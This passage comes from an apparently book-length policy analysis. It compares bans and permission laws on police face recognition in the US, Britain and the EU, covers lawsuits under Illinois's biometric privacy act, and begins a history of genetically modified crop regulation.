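Bans come under most pressure when a crime makes the news and police say they could have solved it with face recognition. The Security Industry Association's *U.S. States and Cities Rethinking Bans, Setting Rules for Law Enforcement Use* (2022) emphasizes that the mayor of Portland, Oregon, asked the public and other agencies for help identifying people four months after the city's ban took effect. The association represents companies that sell this equipment, so it had reason to choose that example. But Virginia and New Orleans did relax their bans in 2022, though both still prohibited using the technology for general surveillance.

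### Police who asked someone else to search

In January 2021, The Markup examined seventeen recent bans and found police who said they could still use face recognition. The Washington Post later documented how police did this in San Francisco and Austin, Texas. The San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since 2019, none of which produced a match. The Austin police had made at least thirteen requests since 2020, with more success, according to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*.

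San Francisco's police made five documented face recognition requests in five years under the city's ban, or one a year. Police in Detroit, a smaller city that allowed the technology, ran 115 searches in 2020 alone. The difference is evidence against SFist's conclusion that San Francisco's may have been "a sham ban". The five requests are only the documented ones, and Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, thought the problem was larger. "Police are using it but not saying they are using it," he said, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. But the true total would have to be more than a hundred times the documented one to match Detroit's pace. San Francisco's police might also have searched little without a ban, since they had already stopped testing the technology in 2017.

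Nor was the wording of the ordinance at fault, since its ban on using information from face recognition already covered a neighbouring force's matches.

The largest evasion on record happened under a permission law. New Orleans's 2022 ordinance allowed face recognition only as a last resort in investigating crime, as Bolts describes it, and prohibited its use as a surveillance tool. For two years, officers received live alerts from Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former city policeman, Bryan Lagarde. Its network has 5,000 cameras, and the newer ones can recognize faces. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, and the police did not tell the people they arrested about the alerts. Much of what follows comes from Stanley (2026), *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU campaigns against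 the technology, but in this case it had the emails to work from.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the alerts in April 2025 after concluding that they probably broke the ordinance. State police and federal agencies kept receiving them, according to Biometric Update. The arrangement had no contract. Officers sent photographs from their own phones directly to Lagarde, who decided which faces went on the watchlist. In November 2025, seven months into the suspension, Lagarde emailed a detective that he had "reactivated your account". A privacy researcher who obtained the emails complained about the officers involved, but the department dismissed the complaints, saying that sending a photograph to Project NOLA was not a "use" of face recognition.

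The city considered changing the law to fit the practice. A proposed ordinance would have made New Orleans the first American city with an official programme of live identification, but its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025 after several postponements, citing a need for further study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The permission law was therefore not widened, although officers had already gone well beyond it, and none of them appears to have faced consequences.

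### State laws that allow searches on conditions

Washington State passed an early permission law in March 2020. Its sponsor in the state senate worked for Microsoft, and Microsoft praised the result. Before using face recognition, an agency must publish an accountability report and hold public meetings. It also needs a warrant for ongoing surveillance or live identification, except in an emergency, and judges must report those warrants every year. But the law created no statewide count of ordinary retrospective searches, which are the kind police actually run. King County, which includes Seattle, banned the technology for its own departments in 2021, a month before the state law took effect.

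Massachusetts has the best records. Since July 2021, police there have needed a court order or an emergency to have an unknown person's face searched. The order is easier to get than a search warrant because police need to show only that the result would be relevant to an investigation. The state police run the searches. The state's Executive Office of Public Safety and Security began a yearly series with its *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2022), followed by the 2023 and 2024 reports.

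| Period | Requests | By court order | Emergencies | Searches with a potential match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to August 2022 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| September 2022 to September 2023 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| September 2023 to September 2024 | 45 | 37 | 7 | 14 |

The first period covers twelve months. The later two cover thirteen each and overlap, so two requests from September 2023 appear in both rows. The last row should probably show eight emergencies, since the accompanying list has eight requests without a written order. Even with these corrections, requests rose steeply, which fits the prediction that use climbs as police learn a legal route. The reasons for searching also changed. In the first period, three of the eight requests concerned an armed robbery, a home invasion or a rape. In the last period, three of the 45 concerned a homicide or a rape, while 29 concerned theft,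 fraud, false identity or property damage, including one case of shoplifting. The law never limited searches to serious crimes, so police did not have to stretch it to make these requests.

Still, 45 requests in thirteen months is a tiny number for a state of seven million people. Nobody can tell whether that is fewer than before, because the state police's 2020 records mixed face recognition searches for unknown suspects with checks for fraudulent driving licences, according to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Searches*. The law still exempts the licence checks. The reports also list only the requests that reached the state police, so they would omit any application that a judge refused.

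Virginia's permission law is stricter about the software. The Code of Virginia requires an approved system to have passed federal testing with a true positive rate of at least 98 percent and little variation between demographic groups. Police may use it to identify people they reasonably suspect of a crime, victims, witnesses and unidentified bodies, but not for surveillance or monitoring (WTVR, 2022). Every agency that runs searches must publish figures annually.

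No local police department published data on its use of face recognition in 2023 or 2024, the first two years in which the law let local police use the technology. To find out why, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services surveyed 199 local and campus police departments (*Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies*, 2025). Of the 154 that sent usable answers, 151 had not used face recognition. Of the three that had, two said that publishing the data could have harmed an investigation, which the law accepts as a reason not to publish, and one did not know that it had to report. The official count therefore missed all three. The State Police owned the software, reported no searches from 2022 to 2024, and gave it up in March 2024.

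This is the clearest case against the idea that legal permission alone brings in users. But the conditions don't seem to have restrained departments much either. Among the 132 departments that had never considered the technology, 67 said they lacked the money, 57 had never thought about it, and only eight mentioned difficulty with the state's policy or reporting rules. Small forces with small budgets didn't want face recognition enough to buy it. The approval rules may explain some of the cost, since they exclude cheap or free products that haven't passed the tests, but the survey didn't ask about that. The survey also left out the sheriffs' offices that police much of rural Virginia.

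Virginia's legislature passed a reporting duty that was due to expire in July 2026, but it set no expiry date for the permission to use face recognition. If nobody renews the duty, police will still be able to run searches but will no longer have to publish their numbers, which will make any later growth in use much harder to see.

Maryland's law took effect in October 2024. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024), police may search for suspects in listed crimes, which include violent offences and certain drug, stalking and animal cruelty offences. A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause. Prosecutors must tell the defence which systems and databases police searched, and courts must exclude evidence from an unlawful search. Agencies audit themselves every year and publish totals, and anyone can sue to make an agency comply.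 The state's model policy, from the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, rules out live identification. The legislature's analysts list no warrant requirement for searches, although some press accounts say there is one.

Six Maryland agencies reported 86 searches and 49 possible matches for 2024, according to *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* (Berman, 2026). Montgomery County's police alone ran 71 searches in 2025, which produced 26 leads, so either use is growing or the first year's reports were incomplete. The department's *MCPD 2025 Facial Recognition Annual Data Report* shows that 64 of the 71 searches concerned homicide, rape, robbery or aggravated assault. That is close to the reverse of the Massachusetts pattern, which is what one would expect if lists of eligible crimes make a difference. The county found no unauthorized use, but it was reviewing its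 own police.

Berman, a lawyer who teaches in Baltimore, also describes a Maryland appeals court decision that excluded a face recognition result because prosecutors had disclosed it too late and had not shown that it was reliable. A defendant has no way to challenge a result like this when officers secretly evade a ban.

Some cities let their councils decide whether police may use face recognition, much as San Francisco does for its other surveillance tools. New York became the fourteenth city with some version of this system in 2020, according to New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills, Cities and States Take up the Fight*. Councils approve the tool, not each search, so approval resembles a general permit. Oakland, California, adopted one of the strongest versions in 2018, with a citizens' privacy commission to advise the council. A year later the council amended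 the same ordinance to ban face recognition outright. A licensing system can therefore lead to a ban, and here it seems to have made one easier to pass, because the city already had an ordinance and a body of residents who knew the subject.

### Detroit's rules and three misidentifications

Detroit has the longest series of data and the worst known mistakes. The police bought face recognition software for $1 million in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. In 2019 the civilian board that oversees the department approved a policy that limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, prohibited live surveillance and use at protests, required a supervisor to confirm each match, and allowed a match to serve as a lead but never as the sole basis for an arrest.

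The rules did not prevent a serious error. BridgeDetroit, a local news site, lists three people who sued the city after misidentifications. The cases of Robert Williams and Michael Oliver date from 2019, but police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023, more than three years after the policy took effect. In Williams's case, software suggested him, and a shop employee who had not been present at the theft then picked his photograph out of six. "Lead only" rules commonly fail this way. Police show the match to a witness, the witness agrees with it, and the arrest no longer rests on the match alone.

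Williams's 2024 settlement dealt with that problem. Detroit police may no longer hold a photo line-up based solely on a face recognition lead, and need independent evidence linking the person to the crime. They also had to audit every case since 2017 in which they had used the technology to get an arrest warrant. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the audit but could not immediately provide a summary.

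Searches then nearly stopped. They fell from 115 in 2020 and roughly 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, only one of which produced a lead. The department credits the new policy, which it adopted in August 2024. The dates suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because at the 2023 rate police would have run nearly 60 searches by August, twice the total for the whole year. The lawsuits and bad publicity had probably already made detectives more careful. Either way, most of the restraint came from a victim who could sue and a court that could hold the city to an agreement, five years after the first written rules.

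Detroit no longer pays for its own face recognition software. The Michigan State Police run its searches, and the Detroit Police Department says it includes these in its reports to the board. The department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) recorded no searches that violated policy from the start of the year to mid-February. The state police billed BridgeDetroit $1,000 when it asked for their own count of the searches, which would have allowed a check of the department's figures.

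The ACLU knows of at least fourteen people nationwide whom police wrongly arrested after a mistaken face recognition match. The true number may be higher, because many defendants never learn that police used the software.

### Britain without a statute

In Britain, no Act of Parliament deals specifically with police face recognition, either to ban live identification or to set conditions for it. Police rely on their general common law powers, within the limits of human rights, equality and data protection law.

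South Wales Police scanned the faces of shoppers in central Cardiff in December 2017 and of people near an arms fair in March 2018. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was present both times and took the force to court. The High Court ruled against him in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the force had acted unlawfully, because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also prepared an inadequate data protection assessment and had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges rejected his claim that scanning him had been disproportionate, and they did not say that police needed a new statute. A force could meet most of their objections by writing a better policy.

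Forces did that, and live use grew. Police in England and Wales ran 63 live deployments in 2023 and at least 256 in 2024, when their cameras scanned nearly 4.7 million faces, counting people again each time they walked past. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police alone scanned about three million faces and made 962 arrests as a result. The force then tried cameras on lampposts in Croydon, in south London, monitored remotely with officers nearby. More than 470,000 people passed them during a six-month pilot, and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

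The Metropolitan Police plans to put the same kind of cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued that policing "will fail" if it cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals, as Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) say the police are "rushing ahead" without regulation. In November a hundred London officers began trying handheld devices to check people's faces in the street, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a privacy group that opposes live identification.

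The government promised a law the same month. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces new safeguards and an independent watchdog for this and future technologies. The government plans to put the framework in the Police Reform Bill, which would cover England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses. The official commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras supports the plan but wants more detail on oversight, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

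British police got used to live identification before there was a permission law, which counts against the claim that such laws enable the technology's spread. One can argue that the Bridges judgment served as a permission law because it set out what a lawful policy would have to contain. But the growth came about three years later, and the pandemic and better software may explain that timing equally well. The new statute's effect on the Croydon cameras and the handheld devices will provide further evidence. If Parliament writes conditions that every current use already meets, the law will mostly ratify what police have done. Requiring a judge or the watchdog to approve each deployment would restrain them more.

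### The European Union's ban with exceptions

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(h) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition, or other live biometric identification at a distance, in public places except where strictly necessary for one of three purposes. Police may use it to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation and for missing people. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find a suspect in one of sixteen kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

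Even when an exception to the EU AI Act's ban applies, police can use face recognition only if their country has passed its own law allowing it. A country may allow less than the Act does, or nothing. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They must also notify the national regulators, who report to the European Commission every year.

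The European Parliament had voted in 2023 for a ban without these exceptions, but national governments insisted on them. Digital rights groups argued that the result legitimizes live identification, because it gives any interested government a list of approved purposes and a procedure to copy. Defenders answer that the Act itself authorizes nobody. Live identification by police is illegal in a country that passes no law allowing it, which was less clear before. In August 2025, Czech police switched off a system they had run at Prague airport since 2018, and campaigners there credited the Act.

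Both sides may prove right about different countries. Sweden's government has drafted a law that would let its police use the exceptions, and in such a country Article 5(1)(h) will work as a permission law with an unusually demanding procedure. The article will remain a ban in countries whose governments have no interest in live identification.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament prohibited Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people suspected of any petty offence, including attending a prohibited march. Scanning a crowd live for this purpose would breach the Act, because no petty offence is among the sixteen for which it allows live identification of suspects. If officers take photographs and search them later, the prohibition does not apply, and the search comes under lighter rules for high-risk systems. To prevent evasion, the Act counts identification after a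 short delay as live, but it does not say how long a short delay is. The Act therefore gives a government that wants to identify demonstrators a reason to delay the search.

### How often each kind of law lasted, leaked or widened

| Rule | What became of it | Recorded use or evasion |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco ban, 2019 | In force, with a 2024 exception for drones | At least 5 outside searches by 2024 |
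| Austin ban, 2020 | Still a ban in 2024 | At least 13 outside searches by 2024 |
| New Orleans ban, 2020 | Relaxed after 19 months | No count |
| Virginia restriction, 2021 | Replaced by a permission law after a year | No count |
| California body-camera moratorium, 2020 | Lapsed after three years | Ended a San Diego-area programme |
| Detroit policy, 2019 | Tightened in 2024 | 115 searches in 2020, 9 in 2025 |
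| Massachusetts permission law, 2021 | In force | 8, then 14, then 45 requests in successive reports |
| Virginia permission law, 2022 | In force; reporting duty due to end in 2026 | None reported; 3 departments admitted use |
| New Orleans permission ordinance, 2022 | In force; attempt to widen it withdrawn | Live alerts in breach of it, at least to November 2025 |
| Maryland permission law, 2024 | In force | 86 searches in 2024 |

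Three of the five prohibitions were gone within three years, while all the permission rules remain. The comparison is somewhat unfair to bans, because newspapers report repeals but not a small town's unchallenged ban. The Markup found seventeen bans by early 2021, and most have attracted little attention since. Permission rules have also had less time to fail.

Police got around both kinds of law, and the worst case was under a permission ordinance. On the few figures available, a ban that stays in force results in fewer searches than any permission law where police want the technology. San Francisco, under a ban, had fewer documented searches in five years than Montgomery County, under a permission law, had in a typical month of 2025. Virginia kept searches as low as San Francisco did with a permission law, mostly because its police weren't interested in the technology.

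No American permission law in the table has come to allow live identification. Numbers have clearly grown only in Massachusetts, and they fell in Detroit. Police use in Britain, which had no dedicated law, expanded far more than in any of these places, from a trial in Cardiff to millions of scans a year. But British police also have more funding for face recognition and meet less organized opposition than police in San Francisco, so the lack of a statute explains at most part of the expansion.

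Journalists and a private researcher exposed the evasions in San Francisco, Austin and New Orleans from police documents, in some cases years after the searches began. Maryland requires that the defence be told about a search, which gives someone a reason to look for one in every prosecution. A city with a ban could impose the same duty by requiring prosecutors to state whether any agency anywhere ran a face recognition search on the defendant.

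## Lawsuits under biometric consent laws

Detroit's police tightened their face recognition rules after a man they had wrongly arrested sued the city. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 similarly lets people sue private companies that record their fingerprints or faces without written permission, though it doesn't apply to the police. People have filed thousands of lawsuits under the act, so it is the best available test of whether a consent rule reduces the collection of biometric data or only adds paperwork.

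### What a company has to do

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires an employer that wants its workers to clock in by fingerprint to tell each worker in writing, before the first scan, that it is collecting the fingerprint, for what purpose and for how long. The worker must then sign a release. The employer must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the fingerprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the worker's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may disclose the fingerprint only with consent or in a few other cases, such as under a warrant. The same duties apply to voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face.

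The statute bars companies from selling biometric data or otherwise profiting from it, even if people agree to the sale. It is therefore a conditional permission law that contains a use prohibition.

Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. A company owes $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater. The court can also award lawyers' fees and order the company to change its conduct.

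The person scanned in effect acts as a licensing authority, but is not always free to refuse, because an employer may make the release a condition of employment. The act also exempts government agencies, their contractors, and banks covered by federal financial privacy law.

Companies had chosen Chicago to test fingerprint payments in grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias, and the Illinois legislature found that "many members of the public are deterred from partaking" in such transactions. The legislature was not trying to keep biometrics out of the state. It evidently hoped that regulation would reassure these people and help legitimize the technology.

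### Similar duties in Texas and Washington State

Texas's current biometric law dates from 2009 and Washington's from 2017. Both leave enforcement to the state attorney general.

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before collecting | Written notice and signed release | Notice and consent, not necessarily written | Notice, consent, or a way to prevent later commercial use |
| Keeping | Until the purpose is met, at most three years after last contact | At most a year after the purpose ends | No longer than reasonably necessary |
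| Selling | Prohibited | Prohibited, with a few exceptions | Allowed with consent or in listed cases |
| Who can sue | Anyone aggrieved | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Cost of a violation | $1,000 or $5,000 to the person | Up to $25,000 to the state | Penalties under consumer protection law |

Washington's law is by far the weakest. A company can comply by giving notice alone, security uses are exempt, and the definition leaves out data generated from photographs, which excludes much face recognition. A separate Washington law on health data, passed in 2023, covers biometrics and lets people sue. Portland, Oregon, and New York City also allow private suits under ordinances that took effect in 2021, according to Legal Dive.

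### How the lawsuits multiplied

For years almost nobody used the Illinois law. That changed with Stacy Rosenbach's lawsuit against Six Flags, which had taken her fourteen-year-old son's fingerprint for an amusement park season pass without the required consent. Six Flags argued that the boy had suffered no actual harm. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a violation of his rights under the act was enough to sue, even without actual harm.

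*The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) examined 909 cases filed in federal courts between January 2015 and September 2024. Filings rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020. The study leaves out cases that stayed in state courts, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also reported a rise. Its *New Research Shows IL Privacy Lawsuits on the Rise* gives nearly 300 suits in 2019, almost four times the 2018 figure.

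Latrina Cothron, who managed a White Castle restaurant, had to scan her finger to open her pay stubs and the company's computers. In February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in Cothron v. White Castle that each scan gave her a new claim. White Castle calculated that damages for its 9,500 current and former workers could exceed $17 billion. The majority said concerns about such large damages were a matter for the legislature and asked it to make its intent clear. Such lawsuits in the state's circuit courts rose 65 percent after the ruling, according to a Bloomberg Law analysis cited by Corporate Compliance Insights.

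The legislature responded in August 2024 by amending the law. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, for which the person can recover at most once. The same rule covers repeated disclosure to the same recipient. The amendment also made clear that an electronic signature counts as a release.

Courts then disagreed about whether the amendment applied to pending cases. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said that the Union Pacific railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times, which would have come to $7.5 million at $5,000 a scan. In April 2026 a federal appeals court held that the amendment applied to him because it changed only the remedy, not what companies must do (Seventh Circuit's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026)). That capped his claim over the scans at $5,000. Several state courts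 had ruled the other way, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, and Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* notes that the federal decision does not bind them.

New suits have fallen sharply since the amendment, according to a manufacturers' association in TMA News' *Illinois' Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*. Biometric Update's *Illinois business community fighting for further reform of biometrics regulation* reports that business groups, with large technology firms prominent among them, were still pressing for further changes in October 2025. If the law had mainly made biometrics respectable, the companies that sell and use the technology would have little reason to fight it this hard.

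### Companies that withdrew a product

The biggest case was against Facebook, whose Tag Suggestions feature made a template of each face in users' uploaded photographs and suggested whom to tag. Illinois users sued in 2015. The judge rejected the first proposed settlement partly because it did not appear to require meaningful changes from Facebook. The second raised the payment by $100 million to $650 million and had stricter terms. According to the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), Facebook would turn face recognition off for everyone who had not actively agreed to it, and delete the templates of Illinois class members who did not give express consent. A product manager testified that the new default would apply worldwide.

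Facebook had already moved in this direction in 2019, when it stopped using face recognition on people new to the setting unless they turned it on (Facebook (2019)). JURIST's *Facebook settles landmark privacy class action suit for $650M* (2021) attributes that change to the lawsuit and other privacy concerns.

In November 2021 the company, by then called Meta, shut the system down and said it would delete more than a billion templates. *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (Pesenti, 2021) reports that more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. These figures help separate the effect of consent from the effect of being sued. Asking for consent seems to have excluded up to two thirds of daily users. The Illinois law would have let Meta keep using face recognition on the rest, so something other than the consent rule ended the feature.

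Jerome Pesenti, then Meta's vice president for artificial intelligence, said Facebook was shutting down its face recognition system because of growing concern in society and the lack of clear rules. He didn't mention the lawsuit, but a company has little reason to encourage more lawsuits by saying that one changed its behavior. The Federal Trade Commission had also ordered Facebook in 2019 to delete some face data and get express consent in future, according to EPIC. The lawsuit was probably an important cause, but nobody outside the company can say how important.

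A consent rule works as a ban for a company like Clearview AI, whose facial search engine runs on photographs copied from websites and which never had a practical way to ask for consent. The ACLU and groups representing survivors of domestic violence, among others, sued Clearview in Illinois in 2020. The ACLU's *Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* describes the 2022 settlement, in which Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving private companies and individuals access to its database, with narrow exceptions. Clearview also agreed to stop serving Illinois police and other state agencies for five years, until 2027, which the state's biometric privacy act could not have required because it exempts government contractors.

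The settlement restricted Clearview's sales more than its collection of photographs. Banks remained possible customers, and the company could still sell its algorithm without the photographs, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clearview AI agrees to limit sales of its facial recognition database*. The database had grown from three billion images in 2020 to 20 billion by the time of the settlement. Clearview agreed to keep trying to filter out photographs from Illinois and to let the state's residents block their faces from search results, but it kept the rest of the database.

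Some companies have kept products out of Illinois. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog Aibo there because the dog recognizes faces. In 2018 Google blocked users in Illinois and Texas from a feature that matched selfies with museum portraits. Meta excluded both states in 2024 when it announced that it would use face recognition to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' pictures. In these cases a consent law did keep a product away, but the products are hardly the most worrying uses of the technology, and Meta's was meant to protect people from fraud.

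### Companies that added a signature

Most defendants are much more ordinary than Facebook. Workers brought 58 percent of the federal cases that Fensom and colleagues studied, usually over time clocks, and 83 percent of the workers' cases involved fingerprints. These employers can easily comply by requiring workers to sign a release as a condition of the job, and can then keep collecting as much data as before.

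Some employers may have given up biometric time clocks. In February 2022, lawyers said that large employers were reconsidering them, according to Bloomberg Tax's *As Biometric Lawsuits Pile Up, Companies Eye Adoption With Care* (2022). But lawyers who advise on the risk are likely to hear from the most worried companies, and counts of lawsuits don't measure how many clocks are still in use.

The lawsuits also did not stop companies from introducing new biometric products. Federal cases over software that watches students during online exams rose from one in 2020 to eight in 2021, after universities adopted it in the pandemic. Cases over voice recognition and over tools for trying on make-up or glasses on a screen also increased. Many firms had probably not heard of the Illinois law or thought that they complied with it, since a company certain that lawsuits would ruin it would not have launched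 these products there without proper consent.

The act has also influenced how companies build products. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. The ruling gives manufacturers a reason to keep face data on the device rather than on their own servers, which also makes a mass leak less likely. But *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (2022), a study of the act's court records, warns that the way engineers translate the act's terms into technical requirements may push development in directions that legislators did not intend.

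### Did the damages fit the harm?

Employers' lawyers and business groups have a strong complaint, since a worker who scans a finger to clock in usually knows what the machine is doing, and most of these plaintiffs never alleged that anyone had stolen or misused the data. *BIPA's Devastating Effects on Illinois Businesses*, by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, describes a "deluge of lawsuits" with few defences and potentially astronomical awards. Chamber of Progress' *Who Benefits from BIPA* (2023) found that 88 percent of suits came from disputes over workplace time clocks, a higher share than in the federal cases alone. In eight consumer settlements, lawyers received an average of $11.5 million per firm per case and individuals received $506.

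A technology industry group sponsored the study, and one very large case can heavily skew an average over eight settlements. But the gap between what lawyers and clients receive is real, and a $17 billion bill is out of proportion to a missing consent form.

Supporters of the act reply that a person can't replace a fingerprint as they would a stolen password, and that the harm may come years later and be impossible to trace. Fixed damages exist for injuries that are hard to prove. In Rosenbach, the Illinois Supreme Court added that complying costs a company very little compared with the harm the act is meant to prevent. Capitol News Illinois reported in 2023 that the law's backers called the outcry over the court rulings "fear mongering".

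The amounts companies paid support the backers on this point. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker, which was less than a tenth of one percent of the sum it had warned of. A jury ordered BNSF Railway to pay $228 million for fingerprinting 45,600 people at its rail yards. The judge threw out the award, and BNSF settled for $75 million, or about $1,640 per person before lawyers' fees. Facebook's settlement paid at least $345 to each of the roughly 1.6 million people who filed claims. They were 22 percent of those eligible, so the minimum damages for everyone would have been around $7 billion, eleven times what Facebook paid.

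Settlements can also be small when the potential harm is large. According to the Seventh Circuit's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026), a Clearview search can reveal a stranger's identity, relationships, politics and religion. Yet in the ACLU case the company paid only $250,000 in legal fees. In a separate class action, it could not afford a large payment, so the lawyers agreed to a share of its future value, equivalent to a 23 percent stake. The people in Clearview's database would have received more if the company had prospered. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected that the deal made them endorse what they were suing over.

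The appeals court cancelled the settlement in July 2026 because nobody had represented the people covered only by the nationwide claims when the lawyers divided the money. Those people were to get one share each, while Illinois residents got ten. The court saw nothing inherently wrong with payment in equity. But such a deal gives victims a financial interest in the technology's spread, which is the larger problem for a remedy meant to restrain it.

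### Private suits and state suits

Texas had a biometric consent law for almost thirteen years before its attorney general first sued under it, in February 2022. The defendant was Meta, which had already shut down its face-tagging system. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years. That is more than twice the Illinois settlement but almost the same per resident, about $48 in Texas and $51 in Illinois. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion in a settlement that also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing. Google said the deal required no new changes to its products.

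The Illinois suits affected conduct sooner than Texas enforcement did. They led Facebook to change its default setting worldwide, so Texans benefited from a case that their own law did not let them bring. State enforcement depends on an attorney general's interest, and no Texas attorney general sued for more than a decade. A private suit needs only a plaintiff and a lawyer who expects to be paid, but lawyers are as ready to sue employers who forgot a consent form as companies that secretly scan faces.

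Still, a law can deter companies without allowing private suits. Google withheld its portrait feature from Texas four years before the state first sued anyone under its biometric law, presumably because it feared a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, though none had yet been imposed. Neither Google nor Meta excluded Washington, which has a weaker consent rule and no comparable settlements.

Illinois allows a cleaner comparison over time because its consent duty stayed essentially the same from 2008 to 2026, while the courts and legislature changed what a violation could cost. Lawsuits were rare until Rosenbach removed the need to prove harm, multiplied afterwards, and fell when the legislature limited damages. Most of the pressure on companies therefore came from the remedy. The consent requirement determined how they responded, since companies that could easily get a signature got one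 and kept scanning, while those that could not reach the people they scanned had to give up customers or features.

The 2024 amendment probably leaves enough pressure on employers to make them ask workers for a signed release. Aljets (2026) reports in *ITS Technologies & Logistics settles biometric privacy class action for $925,000* that a logistics company settled a time-clock case in October 2026 for that amount, or about $964 for each worker who files a claim. A release form costs almost nothing, but a settlement of $964 a worker gives employers little reason to remove the clocks when a signed form is enough.

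## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

An Illinois employer could satisfy the biometric law by getting workers to sign a form, but a company selling genetically modified (GM) seed needs government approval. Both the United States and the European Union had approval systems before the first GM crops went on sale. American farmers now plant GM varieties on nearly all their maize, soybean and cotton land, while European farmers grow a single GM crop on about 70,000 hectares, almost all of it in Spain.

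The technology behind these crops began with a moratorium, which scientists imposed on themselves.

### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in human intestines. He postponed the experiment because colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They wanted the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them.

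No law enforced the pause, but as far as anyone knows laboratories observed it. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to proceed. They concluded that most of the work should resume, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They recommended postponing a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

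In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited releasing modified organisms into the environment. They bound only researchers at institutions that received NIH money, while companies promised to comply voluntarily. Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, soon broke the guidelines by using a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved piece.

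The NIH loosened the guidelines starting in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no advance approval. Critics of permission laws would expect this loosening, but researchers had meanwhile tested the risks and found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in people.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a better case for the critics. In 1976 its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them, and in 1977 it allowed them under conditions slightly stricter than the federal ones. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Companies there knew the rules while other towns were still arguing about theirs, though the two universities were probably a stronger attraction.

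The American pause was short largely because the scientists who called it wanted to resume their work and helped write the conditions for doing so. Crops raised an issue those scientists had put off, the deliberate release of modified organisms.

### The American system

In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Officials had decided that GM organisms posed the same kinds of risk as other organisms, so three agencies could regulate them under existing statutes. The Department of Agriculture would check whether a plant might harm other plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would regulate any insecticide the plant produced, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee food.

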